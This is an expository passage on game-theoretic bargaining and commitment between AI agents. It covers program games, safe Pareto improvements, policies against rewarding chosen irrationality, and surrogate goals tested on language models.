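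In Acharya and Grillo's simple game, inspection makes it more attractive for A to bind itself to attack. When doubt about rationality is small, a strategic A that bluffs gets no more than the 2 it would get from peace. If A instead binds itself to attack and to answer retaliation with total war, and lets B verify this, B does best to surrender and A gets 3. If B has already bound itself to retaliate, however, the result is total war and both get 0. Binding itself is therefore a mistake for A only if the chance that B has done so is more than one in three.

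*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen between programs that read each other's code perfectly. Two people send AI assistants to agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both people get 0.

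Each person must choose a program before seeing the other's. A program that always gives way earns 1 if the other insists on its favourite time and 0 if the other also gives way, because they then choose different times. A program that always insists earns 3 if the other gives way and 0 if it doesn't, so insisting is better when the chance that the other will give way is above one in four. If each person puts this chance at one half, both choose programs that insist, and they don't meet. Each program can see that the other will never give way, but neither can change what it does in response.

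Clifton therefore thinks that better disclosure alone cannot prevent incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit before knowing what others have committed to. He also warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging threats. His evidence is unpublished modelling by his organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports a related 2023 finding that letting agents simulate each other can help when distrust is the only barrier to cooperation, but can also do harm by enabling new threats.

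### Refusing to reward chosen irrationality

One response is a policy of never conceding to an agent that chose to become irrational. If A expects B to follow this policy, A expects to get 0 from becoming irrational, compared with 2 from peace. A rational A then has no reason to become irrational, so B never has to carry out the policy.

This policy works only if A learns of it before binding itself and believes that B will follow through. But once a bound A has attacked, B would do better to surrender. B is therefore committing itself to act against its own later interests, which is what it objects to in A. A could adopt the same policy and refuse to yield to B's "chosen irrationality". If the two disagree about who is making the threat and who is resisting it, their policies are themselves incompatible commitments.

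B must also be able to distinguish chosen irrationality from native irrationality, which comes from an agent's design or training and not from anyone's wish to win concessions. Reading the code isn't enough, because two agents with identical code can have different histories. B would need training records or design documents, which A might forge. A could also build a successor that follows the reckless rule from the start. The successor wouldn't have chosen the rule itself, so B would have to find out why A built it that way.

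A policy of refusing only opponents who chose to be irrational can't deter those who are natively irrational, and mistaking one kind for the other can lead to large losses. In Ellsberg's blackmail example, the victim loses 1 by giving in and 1,000 in a war. Suppose 1 percent of opponents are natively irrational and will go to war if refused. A victim who never gives in loses 10 per encounter on average, while one who always gives in loses at most 1. A victim who follows the policy does better than one who always gives in only if it misjudges fewer than about one in ten of the natively irrational opponents. This assumes that the policy deters everyone else.

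Mistaking chosen irrationality for the native kind does less harm. If the blackmailer would gain 1 from a concession and would also lose 1,000 in a war, a 0.2 percent chance of refusal is enough to stop a rational blackmailer from binding himself. The victim could therefore refuse at random two times in 1,000, without trying to tell the two kinds apart, and would lose only about 0.03 per encounter to native cases. But if the blackmailer would lose only 10 in a war, the victim would have to refuse about one time in 11, and that loss would rise to about 0.9, almost as much as from always giving in.

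So the policy works best when war would ruin both sides and native irrationality is rare. It doesn't work on an agent that bound itself before hearing of the policy, or one that thinks the policy is a bluff.

### Making failed threats less harmful

If agents may still make incompatible commitments, they can try to limit the damage. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties act that leaves each at least as well off, whatever they would have done without it. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who would have gone to war over a territory but accept a lottery for it instead. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. In Fearon's $100 example, the lottery is worth $50 to each side and the war $30.

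*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) applies the idea to two countries that both claim part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. They agree to first write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. They also commit in advance to a plan for each combination of choices.

| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs under the agreed plans |
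|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The plans use lotteries, some of which give one country the entire seaway. That is worth 8 to the winner and costs the loser only 1. If both write "navy", they toss a coin between fighting and settling by diplomacy. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so every choice compares with the others exactly as before, and neither country has a reason to become more or less aggressive. (The paper prints −5.5 for the worst case, but its own rule gives −4.)

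Under this arrangement, each country needs only to see afterwards whether the other kept its promise, so neither has to know how the other thinks. A court or the fear of losing a good reputation might enforce those promises. The arrangement does assume that both countries would treat the game on paper like the real one. An irrational type whose rule is to send its navy might send it regardless of what was on paper.

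DiGiovanni and colleagues instead give each program a fallback. If the two assistants insist on different times and both programs allow renegotiation, they meet at the third time and each person gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players always do at least as well by accepting a fallback that guarantees each side the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. The programs must be able to read each other exactly, and each player must be confident that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate.

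The fallback has a drawback in the meeting example. Insisting used to risk a payoff of 0, but with the fallback the worst payoff is 1, which is no worse than giving way. Neither person has a reason to give way, so they may end up at the third time more often instead of one of the two better ones. The seaway plans avoid this by raising all the payoffs together.

Another proposal is to change the target of a threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat,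 Bob loses nothing. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

They tested the idea on language models with 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally expensive harmless one. Telling a model to treat the two alike worked much less well than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. The first prompt has the model detect the harmless threat, the second has it translate that threat into the ordinary one, and the third, which doesn't mention the surrogate goal, asks whether to give in. The steps are kept separate because a model that knew nobody would get hurt might refuse more often, and Alice would go back to threatening Bob's business.

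The experiments measured whether models react the same way to both threats, not whether an opponent would believe they do. Alice has to trust that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money, so surrogate goals depend on the same kind of transparency as a proof of rationality. An opponent that follows a fixed rule might also ignore the harmless option and carry out the original threat.
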